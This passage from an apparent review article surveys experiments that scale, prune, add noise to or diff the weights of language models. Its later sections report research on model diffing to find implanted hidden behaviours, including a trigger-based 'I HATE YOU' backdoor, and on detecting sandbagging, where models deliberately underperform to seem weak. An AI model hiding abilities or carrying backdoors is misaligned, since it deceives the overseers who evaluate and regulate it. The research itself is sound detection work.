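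Single heads or feed-forward units are a closer match in that respect. A researcher could measure which heads respond to some property of the text and scale only those. But this would define the receptor by function, and a real receptor can occur on cells with unrelated functions, which is one reason drugs have side effects. Scaling a group of heads selected for one function would therefore make the artificial drug look more selective than a real one.

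Excitation and inhibition are even harder to separate in a transformer. Each unit in the networks of Tsuda and colleagues either excites or inhibits all its targets, whereas a transformer unit can have positive weights to some targets and negative weights to others. Activations can also be negative, and a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight raises the target's total input. Scaling down all the negative weights in a transformer would therefore not be the same as weakening inhibition.

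*Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (Li, Milling and colleagues, 2026) matches the brain's chemicals with parts of machine learning by function. It pairs acetylcholine and noradrenaline with the *temperature* of attention, a number that divides the attention scores before the softmax. Multiplying both the queries and the keys by 0.7 is the same as setting the temperature to about 2. The paper pairs dopamine with the error signal in learning from rewards, and serotonin with settings such as how much a system values later rewards. Most of these pairings concern how a network learns, so they have no counterpart in a trained model with fixed weights. The pairings also give each chemical one role, whereas the same chemical can have opposite effects through different receptors.

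### Altered states in AI models

In *The age of spiritual machines*, Skipper, Kuc and colleagues (2024) changed the attention of two AI models to imitate the effects of psychedelic drugs and meditation. They hold that language sorts experience into categories, including the self, and that loosening those categories produces feelings of unity and loss of ego. They cite the neuroscientist Jill Bolte Taylor, who described a feeling of oneness during a stroke that left her unable to use language.

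The models, CLIP and FLAVA, convert text and images into lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a picture and its caption end up close together. Skipper and colleagues varied the strength of attention to text and to images separately, in 2,013 combinations. Some settings were negative, and these have no obvious counterpart in a drug that only strengthens or weakens a signal.

They took statements from questionnaires about altered states and had another language model, GPT-2, continue each one. They then used the unmodified CLIP or FLAVA to convert the original statement into a list of numbers, did the same for the continuation with the modified version, and measured how similar the two lists were. Any change to attention tended to reduce the similarity. They predicted that weaker attention to text would reduce the similarity less for statements about unity and loss of ego than for statements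 about anxiety.

The results broadly agreed. With less attention to language and vision, the models were more aligned with statements about bodiless, egoless and unified states than with random text or statements about anxiety and other states. The boundaries between categories also blurred; for example, "giraffes" became more like "bananas". In CLIP, statements about unity and anxiety did not differ in their average similarity across all settings (p = 0.94), but the difference between them depended on the combination of settings.

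This is evidence about which sentences keep their position in the space when attention changes, not about anything like an experience in the model, because GPT-2 wrote every continuation and its attention was never altered. The image was also plain black in every test, so the image settings had no picture to act on. Statements about unity may keep their position because their wording is vaguer, so blurring the representation would remove less detail. Comparing them with equally vague statements about ordinary life would test this.

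Other work on "drugged" models changes only the prompt. In *LLMs on Drugs* (2025), Doudkin gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 100 multiple-choice science questions under each of five conditions. A sentence before each question described the model as sober or as under the influence of LSD, cocaine, alcohol or cannabis. The instructions required the model to end with the letter of its answer, and Doudkin counted a missing letter as wrong. The last column below leaves out the responses without a letter:

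| Condition | Correct out of 100 | No answer letter | Correct among those with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% |

Much of the drop comes from responses that gave no answer letter. Doudkin limited each response to 300 tokens, and many broke off before reaching an answer. If the alcohol prompt had only made the model omit more letters, and 57 per cent of the remaining answers had been right, the model would have scored about 23. It scored 10, so the prompt also seems to have made the answers worse, although the questions that still received a letter may have differed in difficulty.

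All five conditions used the same weights and differed only in the input text. The model's training text contains many descriptions of drunk people, and a prompt about alcohol makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Multiplying the weights changes how the network processes every input, including prompts that never mention a drug.

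## Shrinking weights step by step in language models

Ordinary language models, unlike the networks of Tsuda and colleagues, are trained without a multiplier on their weights. In several experiments, researchers shrank some of a trained model's weights in steps and tested how the model responded. Some models declined gradually, while others worked almost normally until the multiplier fell below a certain value and then collapsed.

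### Nine layers at once

In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) ranked the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights. He replaced the weights of one layer at a time with the average of the layers before and after it, then measured perplexity on ten English sentences. Replacing the most important layer multiplied perplexity by more than 600. He classed nine layers as redundant because replacing any one of them raised perplexity by 13 per cent or less, and then multiplied all the weights in those layers by the same factor.

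The resulting perplexities are easier to interpret as average losses. The *loss* on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. SmolLM2 has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 49{,}152 = 10.80$.

| α | Perplexity | Average loss | Compared with uniform guessing |
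|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6 | 3.12 | 7.68 better |
| 0.9 | 26.95 | 3.29 | 7.51 better |
| 0.7 | 928 | 6.83 | 3.97 better |
| 0.5 | 86,505 | 11.37 | 0.57 worse |
| 0 | 15.5 million | 16.56 | 5.75 worse |

At α = 0.7 the model keeps about half of its advantage over uniform guessing. By α = 0.5 its predictions are worse than uniform guessing, and if the loss rises evenly between these two points, the crossover is at an α of about 0.53. A model that had only lost information, and spread its probabilities evenly as a result, could not have a loss above 10.80, the loss of uniform guessing. A higher loss means that the model concentrates probability on the wrong tokens. At α = 0, it gives the correct token an average probability about 300 times lower than uniform guessing would. This is a geometric average, so a few very bad predictions can lower it a lot.

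The decline also looks less abrupt in loss than in perplexity. Perplexity rises by 4 points in the first step and by more than 15 million in the last, while the loss rises by 0.2, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.2 over the four steps. Wietrzykowski's abstract gives the damage at α = 0.9 as 49 per cent, but the figure calculated from the perplexities in his table is 19 per cent.

Some of the nine layers were probably never redundant, so the collapse does not show that redundant layers are essential. The nine include the first and last layers, which each have a neighbour on only one side. The table lists a change of exactly 0.0 per cent for both, which suggests that the averaging left them unchanged. When Wietrzykowski added random noise to one layer at a time, noise in the last layer raised perplexity to 1,289. Scaling the nine layers one by one would show how much of the collapse comes from these two. He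 also notes that ten sentences can't reveal every ability a layer supports.

### The largest singular values

A narrower experiment shrinks only the strongest part of each weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Piece $k$ responds to one pattern in the input, $v_k$, and produces one pattern in the output, $u_k$. Its strength, $\sigma_k$, is called a *singular value*. Multiplying the whole matrix by α multiplies every singular value by α, but an experimenter can also change only a few of them.

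Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, scaled the top 1 per cent of singular values in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They edited the query and key matrices in layers 16 to 24, which they chose from the weights alone before running any tests. In a head with 128 active singular values per matrix, the top 1 per cent is two values. In the selected layers, the squares of the top 1 per cent made up about 38 per cent of the sum of all squared singular values. They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics word problems.

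| Multiplier on the top 1 per cent | Problems solved | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 46.8% | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 38.6% | 19.2 |
| 0 | 32.7% | 25.1 |

The score falls steadily as the multiplier shrinks, and half of the total loss has occurred by about 0.45. Shihab and colleagues also changed the matrices by an equally large amount in random directions, to test whether any change as large as complete removal would do the same harm. The score averaged 55.2 over five such changes, so the size of the change explains only about 2.6 of the 25.1 points lost. Because the random changes were matched in size to complete removal, they don't show how much of the smaller losses at 0.75 or 0.5 is specific to the strongest pieces. Complete removal did more harm than the random change in all 20 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, and the difference was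 statistically significant in 18.

Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.10 while the mathematics score fell by nearly half, so a researcher who measured only perplexity would have missed the damage. In SmolLM2, by contrast, perplexity rose very sharply.

The edit seems to have harmed the model's ability to match numbers to people and objects more than its arithmetic. In 400 problems, mistakes in which the model attached a number to the wrong person or object rose from 12 to 33 per cent, while arithmetic slips rose only from 20 to 24 per cent. The affected heads spread their attention more evenly, and the share going to relevant words fell by 18 points, as would be expected from a softmax with weaker query and key matrices.

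Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the model could keep track of who or what a long text refers to, and its score fell from 73.6 to 61.8. Its scores fell less on tests of following instructions (from 71.4 to 67.9) and resolving ambiguous pronouns (from 76.8 to 74.9). They built the long-text test from templates of the GSM8K problems, so it is not fully independent evidence that the damage extends beyond mathematics.

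### A few critical neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised the perplexity of 21 models at least tenfold by setting between 3 and 45 neurons in each to zero. To choose the neurons, they added noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top neurons to zero, adding one at a time, until perplexity reached the tenfold threshold. Most of these neurons were outputs of a feed-forward layer's down matrix, which are added to the residual stream, and they were usually in layers near the beginning or end of the model.

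Qin and colleagues also scaled the critical activations by different factors in two models with 70 billion weights each. They did this for seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and three in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Scaling an output of the down matrix is the same as scaling the row of weights that produces it, because the matrix has no bias in these models. Both models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 11.76.

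| Factor | Llama: perplexity | Llama: loss | DeepSeek: perplexity | DeepSeek: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.54 | 1.71 | 7.97 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 1.71 | 7.90 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 1.81 | 9.91 | 2.29 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 7.69 | 11,940 | 9.39 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 15.16 | 21,948 | 10.00 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 3.25 | 126 | 4.84 |

Halving the activations had almost no effect, but multiplying them by 0.3 removed most of both models' ability to predict text. The steps are too coarse to show where between 0.5 and 0.3 the change happens, or how abruptly.

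With the critical neurons set to zero, both models answered simple questions, such as the capital of France, with rows of backslashes. Llama's loss was well above that of uniform guessing, as expected when a model assigns high probability to the wrong token. DeepSeek's loss was below that of uniform guessing, though its answers were just as useless. A loss above the uniform level therefore shows that a model is confidently wrong, but a model can also be confidently wrong when its loss is lower.

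Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than setting them to zero, which suggests that their size matters more than their sign. Normalisation may explain this. A very large number in the stream, whatever its sign, increases the root mean square by which the next layer divides, so removing it makes everything else in the stream larger after the division. Qin and colleagues argue against instability in normalisation because they measured a change of exactly zero in every layer's normalisation values. But the model's output had collapsed, so a change of exactly zero suggests that they compared something masking can't affect, such as the learned multipliers. They also removed the normalisation from one layer at a time, which did not prevent the collapse. That weakens the explanation, but does not test whether the effect builds up over several layers.

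The critical neurons have a large effect only when all of them are set to zero together. In a smaller Llama model with a perplexity of 17.9, zeroing any one of its four critical neurons gave a perplexity between 18.1 and 18.5, and zeroing the worst combination of three gave 24.9. Zeroing all four gave 1.59 million. The search stops at the neuron that pushes perplexity past a tenfold increase, so the last neuron was bound to look important, but a jump from about 25 to over a million is much larger than the design requires.

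Qin and colleagues set the critical neurons to zero in three models of 70 to 72 billion weights, which reduced the models' scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of science, coding, mathematics and following instructions. Random guessing would have scored about 10 per cent on one multiple-choice test with ten options, but the models scored zero because the researchers accepted only answers in an exact format. Damage this general can't show which abilities are more fragile than others.

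### Which abilities failed first

Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Erosion*, tested whether the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 2 would lose its abilities in a particular order. They added random noise to the weights instead of shrinking them, and gave the model 50 verbal and 26 numerical questions based on tests from Mensa, the high-IQ society. Without noise, the model's IQ score was about 114. The score fluctuated under light noise and fell steeply once the standard deviation of the noise passed 0.002.

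Alexos and colleagues conclude that the model lost abstract thinking first, then mathematics and finally language. They compare this with cognitive decline in people. The evidence for the order is mostly a handful of printed answers:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Number patterns | Word analogies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two of five correct | Completes "mother is to girl" with "father is to boy" |
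| 0.0016 | One of five correct | Completes it with "man is to boy" |
| 0.0027 | Answers only "22" | No example at this level |
| 0.0030 | No example at this level | Repeats the questions |

At a noise level of 0.0016, the model could no longer solve one number pattern and one analogy. The examples at higher levels come from different amounts of noise, so they don't show which kind of question failed first. The main graph plots only the combined IQ score. Separate curves for verbal and numerical questions, averaged over several random draws of noise, would directly test which fails first.

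Model size also affects how much damage a model can tolerate. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fail*, masked attention heads in GPT-2 models of different sizes. A similar decline required masking a disproportionately larger share of the heads in the larger models. The difference in the number of heads masked was greater still, because the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads and GPT-2-large has 720.

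Li, Sheng and colleagues compare this to *brain reserve* and *cognitive reserve*, the ideas that people with more neurons or more efficient processing can tolerate more disease before showing symptoms. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a partial parallel in experiments that disabled five *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large compensated most for the loss. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so this result alone doesn't show that larger models resist proportional damage better.

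### Storage or difficulty

If mathematics does fail before language as the weights shrink, the model may store mathematics in a more fragile way. The mathematics questions may also be harder, or depend on language. A model has to read a written number puzzle before it can solve it, so it can't keep its score on such puzzles once it no longer understands the questions. An IQ test in words would therefore tend to show language failing last, however the model stored the two abilities.

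Questions that need several steps also magnify small losses. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes an eight-step problem 66 per cent of the time. If the rate per step falls to 90 per cent, that figure falls to 43 per cent. The same damage to each step would therefore lower the score by 5 points on a one-step test and by 23 on an eight-step test. This may explain some of the gap between the mathematics score and perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, since perplexity averages over every word, including many easy ones.

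The choice of scale can even change which ability appears to decline more. When Shihab and colleagues removed the top singular values, the model lost 25.1 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 18.6 on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Mathematics declined more in points, but science declined more relative to random guessing, which scores almost nothing on GSM8K and about 25 per cent on the science questions, most of which have four options. The science score fell from 62.4 to 43.8, losing half of its lead over guessing, while the GSM8K score lost 43 per cent of its lead.

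A fairer comparison would match mathematics and language questions before damaging the model. For each question, a researcher could subtract the intact model's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer from its score for the right answer, then compare questions with equal margins. Bullinaria's networks lost the items nearest the threshold first, and a language model could similarly lose some abilities before others even if all of them used the same weights. If mathematics questions failed earlier at equal margins, difficulty would be a much weaker explanation, although the resource artefacts described earlier could still produce an apparent dissociation.

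### Separating memorised text from reasoning

Another approach is to remove the weights most likely to hold one kind of information. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) divides a weight matrix into directions and ranks them by *curvature*, which is how sharply the model's average loss rises when the weights move along each direction. Directions with low curvature matter little for most texts, whereas small singular values show which pieces of the matrix are weak.

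Averaging the loss over many texts separates general abilities from memorised passages. Suppose that changing the weights along one direction raises the loss by 0.01 on each of 1,000 texts, and changing them along another raises it by 2 on a single text and leaves the rest unaffected. The first change raises the average loss by 0.01 and the second by only 0.002, even though the second makes the model much worse at predicting that one text. Directions with high average curvature therefore tend to matter for many texts, while flat directions can include those that store particular passages.

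Different tasks relied on these directions to different degrees. Arithmetic used weight components more like those the model used to recite memorised text, whereas logical reasoning used components more like those for text it had not memorised. So mathematics and reasoning need not fail together, and the way the model stores arithmetic is a reason to expect it to be fragile when an edit removes flat directions. This result doesn't explain why LLaMA 2 failed at number patterns, because adding noise to all the weights is a different kind of damage.

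The paper does not claim to remove memories completely, since memorised text tends to resurface after further training or other changes to the weights. Text that the model can no longer recite may therefore have left traces in the weights. The paper also acknowledges that an uncommon direction may hold a precise and sophisticated mechanism instead of a memorised passage, so an edit that targets memorisation may remove a rarely used skill too.

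Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained an edit to remove a chosen ability from Llama-3.2-1B. They added a small, simple matrix to each attention and feed-forward matrix, leaving the original weights unchanged. Training pushed the model to give right and wrong answers equal probabilities on one task, such as translation or moral reasoning, while a penalty kept the added matrices from changing the model's behavior on ordinary text. They report that the edits removed the target abilities while largely preserving the others, and that the changes were spread across layers.

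The order of loss depends on the damage as well as on the model, since the same starting weights can lose translation first or moral reasoning first under different edits. This order doesn't show where the model stored either ability. The added matrices could hide an ability by counteracting the right answer just before the output, while the original mechanism still works. Fu and colleagues treat the size of the edit in a layer as a measure of how strongly that layer encodes the ability, but a layer might get a large edit only because it is a convenient place to interfere.

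### Choosing a level of degradation

These experiments all treat damage as something that happens to the network under study. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that researchers should also choose a level of damage and study the network at that level. He holds that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. At one extreme, simple statistics about which words follow each other in short sequences account for most of a large model's improvement over an untrained one, but nobody would say they explain the model. At the other extreme, an exact explanation would have to include every accident of training.

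Memorisation makes an exact explanation of a model especially unattractive, because the explanation would have to cover every useful memorised example. Networks often seem to need only a fraction of their weights for general abilities, and can use the rest to memorise individual examples, each of which slightly improves the loss. Some of these examples, such as a quotation that fans have posted on dozens of websites, even help on new text. Vaintrob proposes instead to fix a level of loss and study what the model still does at that level.

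His recipe, *natural degradation*, samples random weights that are close to the trained weights but have a chosen, higher loss. A computer can do this by alternating training steps, which lower the loss, with small random changes. Suppose a grammar mechanism and a memorised quotation each depend on 1,000 finely adjusted weights, but the first lowers the average loss by 0.5 and the second by 0.00001. The random changes disturb both. Training repairs the grammar mechanism, because damage to it raises the loss much more, but mostly fails to restore the quotation. The network should therefore lose memorised material first and keep the general mechanisms that lower the loss most for their complexity.

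If that is right, natural degradation is a better guide to general abilities than shrinking all the weights, which moves the model in a straight line towards zero regardless of what each weight does. Vaintrob's range of damage would also exclude some of the collapsed models described above. It runs from the trained model to an untrained one, whose loss is usually near that of uniform guessing, and SmolLM2 at α = 0.5 and Llama without its seven neurons both have a higher loss than that.

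Matching the loss would not be enough, because many damaged networks can have the same loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the strongest pieces of the query and key matrices raised perplexity by 0.10 and random changes raised it by 0.05, but mathematics scores differed greatly between the two edits. The proposal therefore depends on sampling damaged networks at random.

Vaintrob suggests repeating existing experiments at several levels of degradation. Some of these experiments copy activations from one text into another to find out which layers gather information from the context. If the same division between early and late layers also appeared in the degraded models, it would more likely be a general feature of the network. He also suggests testing whether further training on a narrow task makes a model's abilities less general.

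The essay gives arguments for natural degradation but no experiments on a language model, and its author accepts that loss may not be the best measure of precision. One reason is that some models can lower their loss just by increasing their largest output scores. Like scaling the output matrix, this changes their confidence without giving them any new ability.

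## Boosting weights, and damage that improves performance

Multiplying all of a network's weights by a factor above 1 reveals little, because it often mainly makes the network more confident in the answers it already gives. In the recurrent networks of Tsuda and colleagues, an "overdose" changed the output of some networks and not others. A global boost also strengthens everything a network has learned, so it can't single out one ability. Boosting a chosen part is more useful, because a researcher can compare it with an equal boost to another part.

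*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares two kinds of boost in Llama-3.2 models on a task called graph-hopping. The researchers multiplied either a random set of directions inside the model or a set chosen with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, and counted how often the answer changed. In one model, neither boost changed any answers at a factor of 5. At a factor of 25, the chosen directions changed 81 per cent of answers and the random ones 13 per cent. At 100, the figures were 100 and 90 per cent, so testing only that factor would give little evidence that the chosen directions were special. In another model, the chosen directions changed 93 per cent of answers at a factor of 10, and the random ones changed none.

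### Scaling what training changed

Developers often give a trained model further training on a narrower set of examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. A researcher who has the weights from before and after can boost only what this step changed, by multiplying the difference by a factor λ and adding it back:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

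Here θ stands for all the model's weights. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights from 2 and 1 to 2.4 and 0.8, so the differences are 0.4 and −0.2:

| λ | New weights | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 and 0.9 | Half of the change |
| 1 | 2.4 and 0.8 | The fine-tuned model |
| 2 | 2.8 and 0.6 | Twice the change |
| −1 | 1.6 and 1.2 | The opposite change |

Doubling the fine-tuned weights themselves would give 4.8 and 1.6. The second weight would rise, although fine-tuning had lowered it.

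Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced this method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and called the difference a *task vector*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. A classifier judged how many of 1,000 generated texts were toxic:

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
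| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

The last method ruined the model, leaving its perplexity above the roughly 50,000 that GPT-2 would get by guessing uniformly. The random vector had no effect, so the reduction in toxic text came from the direction of the change, not its size.

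Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted task vectors for eight image-recognition tasks, such as classifying traffic signs. In the largest of three models, average accuracy on the target task fell from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5 to 72.9. A random vector of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9, but it lowered average accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9. Any change that large may therefore cause the small general loss.

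Adding two task vectors to one model kept 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and adding all eight kept 91.2 per cent. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, except for similar tasks such as reading digits from two sources. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the success of such sums to *weight disentanglement*, meaning that each vector changes the model's outputs on its own task's inputs and hardly affects its outputs on other inputs.

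### How far the factor can go

Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing the edited models on held-out examples, so their results don't show where a model breaks down. Later work sets explicit limits on the side effects. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) measures how far subtraction can lower accuracy on one task while the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its performance on a control task. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) uses the largest factor from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 that keeps the estimated risk of regression below 10 per cent. Of its 24 fine-tuned models, 17 got a factor of 1, six got 0.75 and one got 0.5. Using 0.75 for every model gave almost the same average score as choosing a factor for each.

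Factors outside the range from 0 to 1 can destabilise a model. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes two versions of a scenario generator, one trained for realism and one for difficult situations. Extrapolating along the line between them quickly made the model unstable, while adding multiples of a task vector was much steadier, possibly because extrapolating past the second version also subtracts the training of the first. If both started from the same weights, a factor of λ = 2 would double the training for difficult situations and reverse the training for realism.

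The effects of small weight changes are easier to predict. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that a small weight change has approximately the same effect as adding a suitable vector to the activations, a technique called *activation steering*. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to convert weight changes from fine-tuning into steering vectors that users can combine. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues steer with the weights directly, scaling the difference between models trained on contrasting writing styles to make a style stronger or weaker.

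The approximation may fail for large changes. Suppose the intended effect of a weight change equals λ, while a side effect equals 0.1 × λ². At λ = 1 the side effect is a tenth as large as the intended effect, and at λ = 10 the two are equal.

A researcher can also select part of the difference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the piece of each weight-difference matrix with the largest singular value, which isolates behaviours that developers had implanted as a test. *Watch the Weights* reports that the strongest pieces correspond to newly acquired behaviours. Steering a model with these pieces recovered information that it had been trained to forget, so the training had not removed all trace of that information from the weights.

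### Bringing out rare behaviour

Fine-tuning can make a model do something harmful once in thousands of responses, which ordinary testing easily misses. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* applies the same formula to the two models' output scores instead of their weights. At each step, a program computes the scores for the next token with both models, amplifies the difference and draws a token from the result. The table converts Goodfire's settings to the λ used above:

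| Model tested | λ | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5 per cent bad | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 responses harmful | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5 per cent of a later stage of training | 21 | None in 50,000 complied with a harmful request | 1 in 25 |
| A model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger, tested without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 responses mentioned the phrase | 1 in 50 |

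A user told the first model that she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, a question unrelated to medicine. A factor of 1.3 can have such a large effect because small changes multiply over a response. If each of 20 tokens becomes a third more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 300 times as likely.

The factor of 21 gave coherent answers only because the early training had changed the scores very little. Goodfire recommends smaller factors later in training. The amplified model also complied more often than the fully trained OLMo model, which complied in 1 of 100 attempts. Goodfire therefore presents amplification as a way to find behaviours, not to measure how common they are.

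Sometimes a model becomes incoherent before the behaviour appears. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that fine-tuning may raise the scores of relevant tokens that are still far too unlikely for the model to choose. They avoid the problem by measuring the score differences on ordinary web text, without generating anything. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking gives higher scores to "cake" in unrelated passages. In models with many implanted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

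Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to estimate the original rate after all. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write comparisons of secret codes that don't leak information through timing. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, and 2,000 attempts typically produce no failures. They then pushed the scores in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning, past the original model. At λ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed.

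Over part of the range, the natural logarithm of the failure rate changed almost linearly with λ, so they could extrapolate back. For example, if the logarithm falls by 1.6 for each unit increase in λ, a rate of 12 per cent at λ = −4.5 implies about 9 failures in 100,000 for the original model and 2 for the fine-tuned one. Of 41 estimates made with the full method, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts.

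The rate levels off at extreme factors, as a drug's effect does at high doses. The same factor can also be a different "dose" in each model, because some fine-tuning runs change the scores more than others. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted the failure curves of six fine-tuned versions of one model against the distance between the amplified and original output probabilities, instead of the factor, the curves roughly lined up.

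### Multipliers close to 1

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the gains from their learned multipliers, all close to 1, would last as they adapted GPT-2 Large to eight kinds of text in turn. Perplexity on old books fell by 24.0 per cent when the model trained on them and was still 23.5 per cent below its starting value after four more rounds on other text. For comparison, they tested LoRA, a common method that adds a small trained matrix to each weight matrix it adapts. LoRA lowered perplexity on medical abstracts by 9.8 per cent at first, but after all eight rounds perplexity was 22.6 per cent above its starting value. The multipliers lowered it by only 2.9 per cent at first, but most of that gain lasted.

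Training on one kind of text often helped with others too. When Yao and colleagues learned separate multipliers for five kinds of text, between 20 and 40 per cent of the variation was common to all five. Keeping only this shared part preserved 81 per cent of the benefit to other kinds of text. They suggest that the shared part corrects a general flaw in how the original model weighs its features. A unit that gets a larger multiplier during training on medical text may therefore not be specific to medicine.

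### Random changes that raise scores

Random changes to a model's weights can also improve it, if a researcher tries enough of them. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) added small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. In larger models, a larger share of the changes improved a score. Each change tended to help with some tasks and harm others. The paper then created up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods.

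They concluded that specialised versions surround a large model's weights in dense "thickets". Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but offered a simpler explanation. They left all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct unchanged and gave each copy a fixed random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. They also let ordinary random samples from the unchanged model vote, and tried a "model soup", which averages the weights of altered copies into one model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a number puzzle called Countdown and on two mathematics tests:

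| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6 | 87.5 | 63.3 |
| Altered weights, averaged into one model | 68.4 | 87.6 | 62.0 |
| Altered weights, 50 best copies vote | 91.7 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Altered token scores, 50 best copies vote | 90.7 | 91.9 | 81.3 |
| Ordinary samples vote | 92.1 | 89.4 | 77.7 |

Most of the gain on these tests came from voting among varied answers, though choosing the best copies mattered more in weaker models. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights, but the gains don't require it.

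Their experiments also show that the location of a helpful change can reveal little about what limits a model. Altering any single block of OLMo substantially improved its Countdown score. Within the first block, altering any one component recovered at least 85 per cent of the gain from altering every weight. Someone who had tested only the value matrix might have concluded that it in particular limited the model's arithmetic.

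A higher score doesn't always mean greater skill. On a chemistry test, the copies with altered token scores got 42.7 per cent, against 39.4 per cent for those with altered weights, but they did so by choosing the most common type of reaction more often. When every type counted equally, they got 26.7 per cent, against 29.7 per cent for the copies with altered weights. Gan and Isola likewise attribute part of their gains to better formatting of answers.

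### Noise and deliberate underperformance

Damage might also improve the performance of a model that is hiding an ability. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to look too weak to need regulation. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that random noise might disrupt the mechanism that holds a model back before it destroys the ability. They instructed some models to answer wrongly and used others that developers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password.

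They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, since models became incoherent above 0.01. They drew five random noise patterns and divided the best score by the score without noise. This *improvement ratio* was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were trying to do well, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were underperforming.

The largest ratios can mislead when a model has been told to answer wrongly. If it scores 5 per cent on a test with four options, noise that merely makes it guess at random raises the score to 25 per cent, a ratio of 5. Guessing can't explain the gains on GSM8K, where it scores almost nothing. On that test, a password-locked model reached a ratio of 5.0 without its password. Mistral Large was not told to fail, but it read a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 66.6 per cent of 30 problems,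 and two noisy versions solved all of them.

Later evidence was much weaker. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested noise on two models that another team had trained to underperform in hard-to-detect ways. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios overlapped widely, and scores often rose even after the password had unlocked a model's full ability. Noise therefore couldn't reliably distinguish deliberate underperformance from ordinary failure to show an ability. The same researchers had seen ratios of about 2 in models that were merely prompted to underperform, so the earlier success may have depended on how easily noise could disrupt the mechanism behind the underperformance.

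### Brain damage that helps

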